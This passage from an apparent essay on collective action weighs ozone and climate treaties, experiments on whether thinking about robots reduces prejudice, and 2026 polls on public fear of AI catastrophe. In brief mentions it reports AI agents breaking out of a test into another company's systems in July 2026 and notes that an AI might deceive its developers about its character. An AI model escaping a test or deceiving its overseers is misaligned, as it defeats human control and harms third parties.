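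Sunstein takes the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates for Montreal from Scott Barrett, the economist who later ran the climate games with Dannenberg. The Kyoto estimates come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The figures are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
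| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| US alone makes the Montreal cuts | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| US alone makes the Kyoto cuts | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the Montreal Protocol would return about $170 for every dollar that Americans spent, and Kyoto less than 4 cents. The second row, which matters most for the theory of cooperation, shows that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had no reason to free ride. Barrett and Dannenberg's players did have a reason to free ride when the threshold was very uncertain, because each expensive chip returned less to its buyer than he paid.

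In the long run, the United States still needed other countries to act. Analysts expected that without controls, the ozone layer would be depleted by 50 per cent by 2100. They expected a loss of 49 per cent if only the United States acted, because other countries' emissions would keep growing, and 1.2 per cent with the treaty.

Sunstein puts the worldwide net benefit of the Montreal Protocol at about $900 billion. He estimates that Kyoto would have produced a net loss of $242 billion, or about half that if some countries' income from selling emission permits counts as a benefit. Kyoto did badly partly because it would have reduced warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, according to Nordhaus and Boyer's calculations. This small effect is a weakness of the treaty and doesn't show that climate change is harmless. Sunstein thinks a better agreement would be in the world's interest.

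All these estimates are open to dispute. Nordhaus and Boyer's figure for the American costs of Kyoto ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade permits. The Clinton administration once expected Kyoto to add $70 to $110 a year to a family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study put the loss at $2,700 per household. The estimated benefits of climate policy also grow considerably if analysts give more weight to future generations or to the risk of sudden catastrophe. Sunstein's explanation requires only that officials believed Montreal was a bargain and Kyoto was not.

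Critics object that he reduces a long political struggle to a calculation, but he has some evidence that the calculation mattered. The Reagan administration was divided over CFCs until the president's economic advisers concluded that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls. One participant called their study a major break in the debate. By then the Senate had demanded action and DuPont had accepted a limit, so the study may have settled an argument that was already moving toward controls.

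The calculation also shows how a government can respond to a danger that few people would feel because it is so distant. The American analysts' estimates covered 178 years and included more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, most of them among people not yet born.

### Substitutes, producers and trade penalties

The Montreal Protocol cost little because companies could replace CFCs, and substitutes arrived sooner and were cheaper than expected. A few large companies such as DuPont and ICI dominated the industry, so negotiators did not have to change the habits of billions of people. Magraw (2008), in a reply to Sunstein, stresses that climate change results from a much wider range of activities than ozone depletion does, and that preventing it requires far more extensive measures. According to the summary printed with Sunstein's 2008 version, Magraw also doubts that cost-benefit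 analysis is reliable.

DuPont's reasons for changing its mind are unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company may have wanted to protect its reputation. It may also have seen a chance to sell substitutes that its foreign competitors could not yet make. In that case it needed a treaty that limited every producer, because customers would not pay more for a substitute while foreign rivals still sold cheap CFCs.

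The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so free riding becomes less attractive as membership grows. For example, a country outside the treaty that sells its CFCs in 50 foreign markets loses a tenth of them if five of those countries join and stop buying from outsiders, and nine-tenths if 45 join. Barrett puts more emphasis than Sunstein does on such enforcement and on leakage, the danger that polluting industries move to countries without controls.

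Developing countries had less reason of their own to join the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs, and people with dark skin are less prone to the skin cancers that ozone loss causes. The protocol's fund and ten-year delay gave them other reasons to join. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 also attracted almost every country, but it did so by letting each choose its own target, and it has no penalty for missing one.

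### Was the ozone hole a substitute cue?

A defender of Gilbert's argument can reply that ozone depletion soon acquired cues. Cancer is frightening, and people could easily connect it with sunbathing. The ozone hole made a gradual chemical change look like sudden damage to the Earth's protective shield. Sunstein himself says that the hole's vividness helped transform the negotiations. On this view, the ozone case confirms that people need something vivid before they act, and climate change has never had an equally effective image.

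The timing supports part of this reply. Governments negotiated for years with little success, then reached an agreement two years after scientists discovered the hole. But American consumers gave up their aerosol sprays, and the government banned them, long before anyone had seen a hole. Fear of cancer may explain this, though Europeans faced the same risk and did much less. In 1987, after the hole had become famous, European governments still wanted only a freeze. ICI changed its position when it saw commercial opportunities in substitutes.

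The reply also applies Gilbert's list too loosely, since cancer and a hole in the sky have no enemy behind them and most of the expected deaths were far in the future. If any frightening image can replace the original cues, people who want cooperation can look for one. The ozone hole is partly an invented image, because it is a region where measured ozone falls below a limit that scientists chose, rather than an actual hole. Climate change also has many frightening images, including burning towns and flooded streets, so a defender of the reply would have to explain why these have not worked as well.

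The high benefits are hard to separate from the fear of cancer in this case, because preventing cancer was much of the benefit. They are easier to separate in a later agreement, made in Kigali in 2016, when governments extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons. These gases had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, so people had no ozone hole or additional skin cancer to fear from them. But substitutes existed, and American manufacturers wanted to sell them. The US Senate, which had opposed the terms of the Kyoto Protocol by 95 votes to 0, approved the Kigali agreement in 2022 by 69 to 27.

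## Robots at work and prejudice between people

A robot that does a person's job is closer to a rival than a refrigerant is. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested whether thinking about robot workers makes people more tolerant of other races, religions and nationalities. Their six studies are among the most direct experimental evidence that a technological threat can unite people.

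Theories of prejudice make opposite predictions about the effect of robots at work. According to realistic group conflict theory, groups become hostile when they compete for something scarce, so if machines leave fewer jobs, native workers and immigrants should resent each other more. In a newspaper article, University of Alberta's *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), the same three researchers cite a precedent from the industrialisation of the late nineteenth century, when Americans demonised immigrants from Eastern Europe and Asia for taking low-paid jobs.

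The common ingroup identity model, which the psychologist Samuel Gaertner and others set out in 1993, suggests a happier outcome. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, from a family to a nation to the human species. According to the model, people treat a stranger better when they think of a group that includes them both. In one study, roommates from different ethnic groups were more likely to become friends if they thought of themselves as sharing a human identity.

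Jackson and colleagues expected robots to strengthen panhumanism, a feeling of belonging with all humans, whatever their race, religion or country. Even people who eat different foods have eating in common, unlike robots. In VICE's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism*, Castelo explained that differences among humans matter less to people when they think of robots as a completely different group. He also mentioned a common threat, but the contrast could have the same effect even if the robots were harmless.

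### Articles, ratings and imaginary bonuses

The paper reports 3,312 participants in total, but the samples analysed in its six studies add up to 3,022, so the total may include a pilot study. The researchers first asked 181 people online how anxious they felt about robots, immigrants, and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. Those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced on three measures, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25.

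This link doesn't show that thinking about robots reduced anyone's prejudice. Before checking whether age, gender or conservatism explained the link, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from that person's answers. This common procedure can create a negative relationship between answers by itself, because someone who rates robots far above their own average must rate something else below it.

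An experiment with newspaper-style articles gives better evidence about cause and effect. Some participants read "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking more and more human jobs. Others read "Robots: Just a Fad?", which dismissed rising automation as largely a myth. The researchers analysed 323 people and compared their attitudes:

| Measure of prejudice | After reading that robots were a fad | After reading that robots were taking jobs | p-value |
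|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the four groups that made participants anxious about the future | 17% | 12% | 0.044 |
| Average number of the four groups that participants would not want as neighbours | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.048 |
| Prejudice against immigrants, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.17 | 0.09 |

All three differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. Two only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third missed it. People who scored high on one measure also tended to score high on the others, so the three results are not independent evidence.

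The researchers also excluded 75 people, almost a fifth of those who finished, because they answered questions about their article incorrectly. If one article was harder to remember than the other, these exclusions could have made the two groups differ in more than the article they read. No one read a neutral article, so the experiment can't show whether the warning reduced prejudice or the reassurance increased it.

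The next experiment had a larger effect. The researchers asked 599 people how they would feel about members of the same four groups in five roles, such as their doctor, their manager or their child's spouse. Half of the participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and this half rated the human groups 7.71 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did (p < 0.001).

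But someone who has just considered a robot as a son-in-law may find any human suitor more appealing by comparison, without feeling closer to humanity. The participants did not rate people of their own race or religion, so the researchers could not check whether those ratings also rose. If they did rise, participants would have become more favourable towards humans in general and might still have preferred their own group just as strongly. Asking some participants to rate a chimpanzee instead of a robot would show whether the effect is specific to robots.

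The experiment on pay avoids part of this problem. Jackson and colleagues asked 729 people to imagine being the treasurer of a future community and to divide $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members. Participants saw each member's photograph and job title, one member at a time, and gave each between $0 and $200. In one version, all 30 were human, with equal numbers of White, Black and Asian people. In the other, about a quarter were robots that lived and worked beside the humans with roughly equal status.

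| How much less participants gave | Community of humans only | Community with robots | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Black workers than to White workers | $4.67 | $1.29 | 0.02 |
| To Asian workers than to White workers | $2.58 | $1.18 | 0.32 |
| To Black and Asian workers than to White workers, among White participants | $4.37 | $1.50 | 0.04 |

The narrower gap between Black and White workers' bonuses is the best evidence in the paper that thinking about robots can weaken a division between people, because a general preference for humans over robots would have raised everyone's bonuses equally. The evidence is still modest, since the original gap was less than 5 per cent of an average bonus, the change for Asian workers could easily be due to chance, and the researchers decided to analyse White participants separately only after collecting the data.

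The robots in this community took nobody's job. Jackson and colleagues therefore conclude that automation can reduce prejudice even when people don't see it as a threat. This finding supports their theory of common identity, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about how people respond to danger. Someone might feel closer to other humans because robots are strange, but have no urge to join those humans in acting against the robots.

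### Does panhumanism explain the effect?

The last two experiments measured panhumanism as well as prejudice. In one, 583 people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, about a situation that had made them very anxious, or about what they had eaten for breakfast. They then sorted 12 groups, including Muslims, gay people and right-wing extremists, into two boxes, one of which also contained them. People who had written about robots put, on average, one more group in their own box (p = 0.004).

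Participants who put more groups in their own box were also less prejudiced. Each additional group was associated with 0.12 points less anxiety about other groups on a seven-point scale, so the researchers calculated that writing about robots had reduced this anxiety by 0.12 points (1.00 × 0.12) through panhumanism.

Yet people who had written about robots were not significantly less prejudiced overall than other participants on any of the three measures (p-values between 0.65 and 0.75). Two of the three tiny differences were toward more prejudice. Similarly, a drug might lower blood pressure, and patients with lower blood pressure might have fewer strokes, yet those who took the drug might have as many strokes as those who did not. The link between panhumanism and prejudice may not be causal. Someone who dislikes Muslims is unlikely to put them in his own box, so the sorting task may partly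 measure prejudice itself.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that sorting the groups was absorbing enough to distract people from the robots, or that the result was due to chance. In the final experiment, they used a simpler measure, asking 607 people to choose one of six pairs of circles to show how much they felt they overlapped with humanity. Participants who had read about robots chose pairs showing 0.65 steps more overlap on average, and rated other groups 5.19 points higher out of 100 (p = 0.003). The researchers recruited many Black and Hispanic as well as White Americans, and found no significant difference in how these groups responded.

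They conclude that panhumanism fully explains the higher ratings, because the difference that remained after they accounted for it was not quite significant (p = 0.07). But each step of overlap went with ratings 3.16 points higher, so panhumanism accounts for about 0.65 × 3.16, or 2.1, of the 5.2 points. That leaves about 3.1 points unexplained, which is more than panhumanism explains, even if the sample was too small to establish that the remaining difference was real.

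The instructions also gave participants a strong hint. They told people who read about robots marrying humans, taking their jobs and running for office to consider how they might feel about other humans in such a world. The comparison group read only that people differ in who they want as leaders and doctors. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and others may have felt closer to humanity simply because they were asked to think about other humans.

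When the researchers combined their studies, thinking about robots reduced prejudice by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. If that estimate is correct, a randomly chosen person who has thought about robots will be less prejudiced than one who has not about 57% of the time. The effect did not differ significantly between studies, so it is less likely to depend on one chance result. But prejudice fell most clearly in two experiments, one in which people rated a robot and one that told them to think about other humans, and both results have simpler explanations.

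### AI in place of robots

No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments exactly. The closest later research, *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, used questionnaires, mainly in China, to study AI instead of robots. It distinguished experience with AI, which requires some understanding of how AI works, from exposure to AI products. Among 806 people, those with more experience identified more strongly with all humanity (a correlation of 0.30), but exposure was not significantly related to this identification.

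A later survey of 981 people also asked whether AI would replace almost all of their jobs. The more strongly people agreed, the more they identified with humanity, even when the researchers took education, age and experience of AI into account. People who thought AI was more humanlike and closer to human ability also identified more with humanity. This fits the idea that people define themselves against a machine only if it seems like another kind of being. A recommendation system that works unnoticed in a shopping app may not have this effect.

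These links were weak, and all the factors together explained less than 14 per cent of the differences in how strongly people identified with humanity. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who already care about humanity's future may take more interest in AI. The researchers call for experiments. They also found a link between experience and identification with humanity in a small comparison of 177 Chinese and American participants, so the link may not be limited to China.

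The same researchers describe unpublished surveys from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Chinese participants in June 2020 identified more strongly with their nation than a different sample had in January, but they did not identify significantly more strongly with humanity. This fits the earlier evidence that common threats promote patriotism.

### Automation and hostility to immigrants

Jackson and colleagues' own research provides contrary evidence. They compared 37 countries and found that explicit prejudice had grown more over 42 years in those that had automated fastest. Rising unemployment explained part of this relationship. The newspaper article describes these as the countries with "the highest density of working robots", but a country with few robots can be adding them quickly.

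A comparison of 37 countries can't show that robots caused the prejudice, since those countries may also have changed in other ways. But research on individuals has found a similar pattern. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, reports 12 studies with 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was more harmful to workers also tended to have more negative attitudes towards immigrants.

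According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, the relationship between worries about automation and fears about immigration remained after Gamez-Djokic and Waytz accounted for political ideology and for worries about unions, inflation and companies moving jobs abroad. Their other studies linked the relationship to two kinds of perceived threat from immigrants: competition for jobs and money, and change to a group's values and status.

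In the final experiment, participants imagined a company that had to cut costs, either by reorganising some departments or by automating tasks that people did. They then decided what percentage of each kind of worker to lay off. Participants whose company was automating chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants than participants whose company was reorganising did.

This experiment is closer to a real decision about jobs than a question about neighbours is, although nobody lost a job. It may measure more than hostility. If participants assumed that immigrants did more of the repetitive work that machines could take over, they were guessing whose tasks would disappear. Decisions based on such guesses would still hurt immigrants, but they would not mean that the machines had made participants like immigrants less.

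Research on workers' occupations also supports a link between automation and hostility to immigrants. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Jobs at risk?* summarises a study by Antti Kaihovaara and Zhen Jie Im, who found that attitudes to migration depended far more on a job's risk of automation than on its risk of being moved abroad. If workers correctly identified what threatened them, the risk of offshoring would presumably matter more, since it at least involves competition with foreigners.

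### Do people blame immigrants because they can't see the machines?

Jackson and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile these findings. One is that the effect of automation depends on how people picture it. A humanoid robot in a factory may seem like a member of another group and so remind people of what humans have in common, whereas a self-service checkout may seem like just an economic improvement and leave workers competing with one another for the remaining jobs.

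They also suggest that people blame immigrants when they don't know that machines caused the unemployment. If a factory replaces half its staff with machines on a single day, everyone can see the reason, but if it stops replacing people who retire, young workers find fewer openings and may decide that foreigners have taken them. Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* combines the two suggestions, contrasting gradual job loss that has no obvious cause with the concrete replacement of people by robots. The published paper presents them separately and leaves both to future research, so neither is a finding of the six studies.

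Many people overlook automation. In a large American election survey in 2016, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Immigrants are also easier for politicians to blame than technology, because a politician can promise to close a border but can hardly promise to get rid of computers.

However, telling people about automation does not seem to be enough to change their views on globalisation or immigration. In three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, making people more aware of workplace automation did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants kept their views against immigration and trade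 even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs.

The studies by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz are also hard to explain by ignorance. People who told interviewers that automation harmed workers knew about the harm, yet they were more hostile to immigrants. In the layoff experiment, participants knew that new technology was replacing workers and still chose to dismiss more immigrants. So if people need to know the cause before they unite, they must also need something else.

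People may need to see robots as members of another group before robots make them feel closer to human outsiders. *Perspective taking and non-human groups* cites experiments in which people's discrimination against robots depended on whether researchers presented the robots as part of the participants' own group or another. A worker who regards a robot as a teammate may therefore feel no closer to the human outsiders who want his job. The preprint cites Jackson and colleagues as well as Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, and concludes that researchers do not yet fully understand the direction of robots' effect on prejudice between people.

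Scarcity is another possible explanation, as in Miao and colleagues' research on crises that threaten resources. Most of Jackson and colleagues' participants had nothing to divide, whereas those in the layoff experiment had to decide who would lose a job. The treasurers also had to divide a limited sum, yet they treated Black and White workers more equally when robots were present. However, they were handing out bonuses in a community where everyone already had a place, and the robots were sharing the money rather than causing the shortage.

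An experiment could test these explanations together. All participants would read that a town had lost 1,000 jobs, but only some would learn that machines were responsible. The machines would be either humanoid robots or office software. The researchers would also vary whether other jobs were available nearby. If awareness is enough, naming the machines should reduce hostility to immigrants in every version. If the machine has to look like a rival, only naming the humanoid robots should have this effect. If scarcity matters most, hostility should depend mainly on whether people can find other work.

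The answer matters for AI because much of the AI that could replace office workers has no body, and employers may introduce it task by task, without dismissing anyone on a particular day. If either of Jackson and colleagues' suggestions is right, this kind of automation is the most likely to turn people against each other. A system that speaks and appears to have intentions might remind people of their common humanity more than a self-service checkout does, but neither the experiments on robots nor the Chinese surveys tested how such a system affects prejudice.

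### From tolerance to action

Like the sorting experiments with Jewish and Arab speakers, the six studies do not show whether more tolerant people also cooperate more. They measured attitudes and how participants divided imaginary money that was not their own, so no one had to make a sacrifice.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to measuring action. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants were asked to read a fictitious politician's statement about the economic effects of automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Participants could then choose a petition about policy on these technologies and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it.

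The pessimistic statement raised by 6.7 percentage points the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene. But the statements as a whole made people less willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues did not study prejudice, so their results do not contradict the experiments on robots. They do show that people who want a government to act on a technology may be no more willing to join others in demanding action.

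Many participants did not act on their stated intentions either. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent of the sample did so on the website. Some may have objected to signing in public or closed the survey when they finished. Signing a petition is also far less demanding than going on strike.

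## What people fear from AI

The evolutionary argument predicts that if AI lacks the cues that alarm people, they will fail to notice or fear its larger dangers, as well as fail to act on them. Pollsters have asked about those dangers many times, and researchers in Zurich have tested how warnings of human extinction affect people's other worries about AI. Some writers argue the opposite, that evolution has led people to fear AI too much.

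### Warnings of catastrophe and present harms

Critics often say that talk about extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this criticism in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for half of the 3,000 in the May experiment, who were British.

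Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms to society or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that all the headlines would have the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

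In the June experiment, which included all three measures, participants thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing immediate harms such as bias, false information and job losses. They also thought a catastrophe was less likely, but rated the impact of both about equally.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. But AI already produces biased and false output, so it is sensible to rate that harm as more likely than human extinction within ten years. A low likelihood rating for extinction is therefore poor evidence that people overlook the danger. The impact ratings are harder to explain. Participants may not have grasped what extinction would mean, which would support Gilbert, or they may have rated both kinds of harm near the top of a scale that stopped at 10.

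The next table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the tests would reach the usual standard of significance by chance, so they adjusted their p-values upwards.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
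| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same (1 to 10) | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

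The warnings made people somewhat more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are increases, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May suggests that the warnings distracted people from immediate harm, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment.

This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out a reader's other worries about AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't show whether such warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that they do, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. Nobody can observe whether that attention would have grown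 faster without such talk.

### Concern before and after July 2026

In June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent when the Pew Research Center first asked the question in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. The overall figure has hardly changed since, but among adults under 30 it rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026.

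A question about AI in daily life covers minor problems as well as catastrophe, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked directly about the larger danger. In September 2026, 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Most Americans therefore say that the danger worries them, although they answered after weeks of news about AI companies' own warnings.

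Few pollsters asked the same question before and after July 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since March. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so a 3-point change could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to its March result.

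Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a larger change. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, but it had already been 40 per cent in 2023. Yearly figures can't show whether the events of July affected opinion. None of these repeated questions mentioned catastrophe, so they could also have missed a rise in the fear of extinction.

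### How likely people think a catastrophe is

People can worry about a disaster they think is improbable, so polls need to ask about probability separately. The polling firm Public First did so for Politico in mid-September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of this and 26 per cent a moderate one.

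Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says that between 55 and 65 per cent in each country saw at least a moderate risk, while between 22 and 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none. An average of 12 per cent thought humanity's destruction almost certain, and Americans were more fatalistic than most. All six countries are wealthy Western democracies, and people elsewhere may think differently.

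Words such as "moderate" have no fixed meaning. One person may call a 2 per cent chance moderate, while another may use the word for a 40 per cent chance. The wording of a poll question also changes the result. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll in which 33 per cent of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. More saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminate many jobs (65 per cent), leave people unable to make their own decisions without it (62 per cent) or increase economic inequality (54 per cent).

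Whether people fear AI too much or too little depends on how dangerous it is, and experts disagree about that. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent if AI reaches human level. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If the true risk is anywhere near these figures, people who think destruction is almost certain fear AI too much and people who see no risk fear it too little, and averaging their answers would hide both errors.

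### AI compared with other problems

Even a widespread fear may rank low among people's worries. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found in early October that half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. More were very concerned about the cost of energy (74 per cent), food and consumer goods (73 per cent), healthcare (69 per cent) and housing (66 per cent). About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs (48 per cent), and far fewer about the stock market (21 per cent).

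AI ranked higher in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which asked specifically about AI for the first time in April 2026. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, lists harm to politics from AI third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war, with 51.9 per cent afraid or very afraid. Harm to the economy from AI came seventh, with 49.7 per cent. The ranks exaggerate the differences, because only 2.2 points separate third place from seventh, and almost as many people (51.8 per cent) feared that someone they loved would become seriously ill as feared AI's harm to politics.

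These surveys let people express concern about as many things as they like. When pollsters ask for a single top concern, a danger that worries most people can be named by almost nobody. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans named terrorism as their top concern, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026), which uses Gallup's figures. By August 2026 fewer than 1 per cent did. An attack with all of Gilbert's features can evidently dominate public attention in a way that AI has not, though the effect did not last.

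### Support for slowing down

Many people say they want governments or companies to act. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, 45 to 51 per cent in each country favoured a pause, and 31 to 40 per cent wanted development to continue.

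Support for a pause depends partly on the alternatives that pollsters offer. In a British poll by Opinium, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 37 per cent favoured pausing the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18 per cent favoured stopping development altogether. Almost one in four respondents said the warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. This reported change in behaviour may simply reflect less trust in the products, and nobody checked whether it happened.

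None of these polls asked whether people would give anything up. Quinnipiac's came closest by mentioning slower development, which most people would hardly notice. The Global Climate Change Survey, by contrast, asked whether people would give 1 per cent of their income. What people do could differ greatly from what they say, as it did with the petitions in Battiston and colleagues' survey.

Some people may do nothing because they think nothing they do would matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who worries about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He feared the danger but saw no way to reduce it, much like Barrett and Dannenberg's players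 when one more chip hardly changed the odds.

### A growing party divide

An October 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6 per cent thought AI very or extremely risky for society, and that attitudes to AI were not politically polarised. A year later, the parties differed clearly on several questions. The figures below come from YouGov (2026); *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which summarises an AP-NORC poll; YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); and the October poll on high risks.

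| View (percentage who agree) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, May 2026) | 77 | 69 | 68 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76 | – | 54 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53 | 45 | 29 |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction (October 2026) | 40 | 34 | 24 |

The gap on the pace of development looks much wider in September than in May, but a different pollster asked the question each time, so the change may not be real. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives better evidence of a trend. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent.

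Conservatives are not naturally less worried about AI. Some years earlier, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reported that they were the more averse group, and an evolved fear would be unlikely to shift from one political side to the other so quickly. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage, so many Republicans may be following their leader, as partisans did on climate change and COVID-19. In a Politico poll, almost half of Trump's voters said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead means taking risks.

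Democrats and Republicans still agree on a good deal. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The parties may therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether to accept it to beat a rival.

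### The case that people fear AI too much

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 essay by a psychologist, starts from the same ancestral world as Gilbert but reaches the opposite conclusion. Before courts and states existed, strangers were a constant threat. Even an abandoned campsite meant that outsiders were near, so natural selection favoured people who became wary at small signs of an unknown mind. People had more reason to fear strangers who seemed more capable, so a sophisticated weapon was a worse sign than a fishing pole. On this account, powerful AI triggers the same fear because it looks like the work of a very capable stranger.

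People imagine that aliens would cross the galaxy to conquer or abduct them, and that an ordinary person becomes dangerous as a ghost. The essay attributes both beliefs to an inborn distrust of outsiders, since neither has much logic behind it. It compares the fear of AI to the sweaty palms of visitors on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, who are safe. This comparison assumes that AI is safe too, which the essay needs to prove. Engineers have tested the walkway. Stories about monsters are also weak evidence of what people believe, because storytellers make ghosts dangerous to avoid a dull story.

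According to the essay, intelligence alone would not make an AI aggressive or eager for conquest, because those traits are complicated products of evolution. Pandas are no less intelligent than fiercer bears, and breeders made dogs both clever and tame. In the essay's view, developers will likewise give AI whatever temperament they want.

This argument is doubtful because breeders could judge each dog by watching how it behaved, whereas an AI might be clever enough to deceive its developers about its character. A system can also do damage without wanting conquest, as when agents taking a test broke into another company in 2026. If Hendrycks is right about competitive pressure, developers may also be less free to choose than the essay assumes. The essay also assumed that AI modelled on the nervous system could do almost nothing, but neural networks, which loosely imitate the nervous system,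 now run the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use.

### Does the origin of a fear show that it is false?

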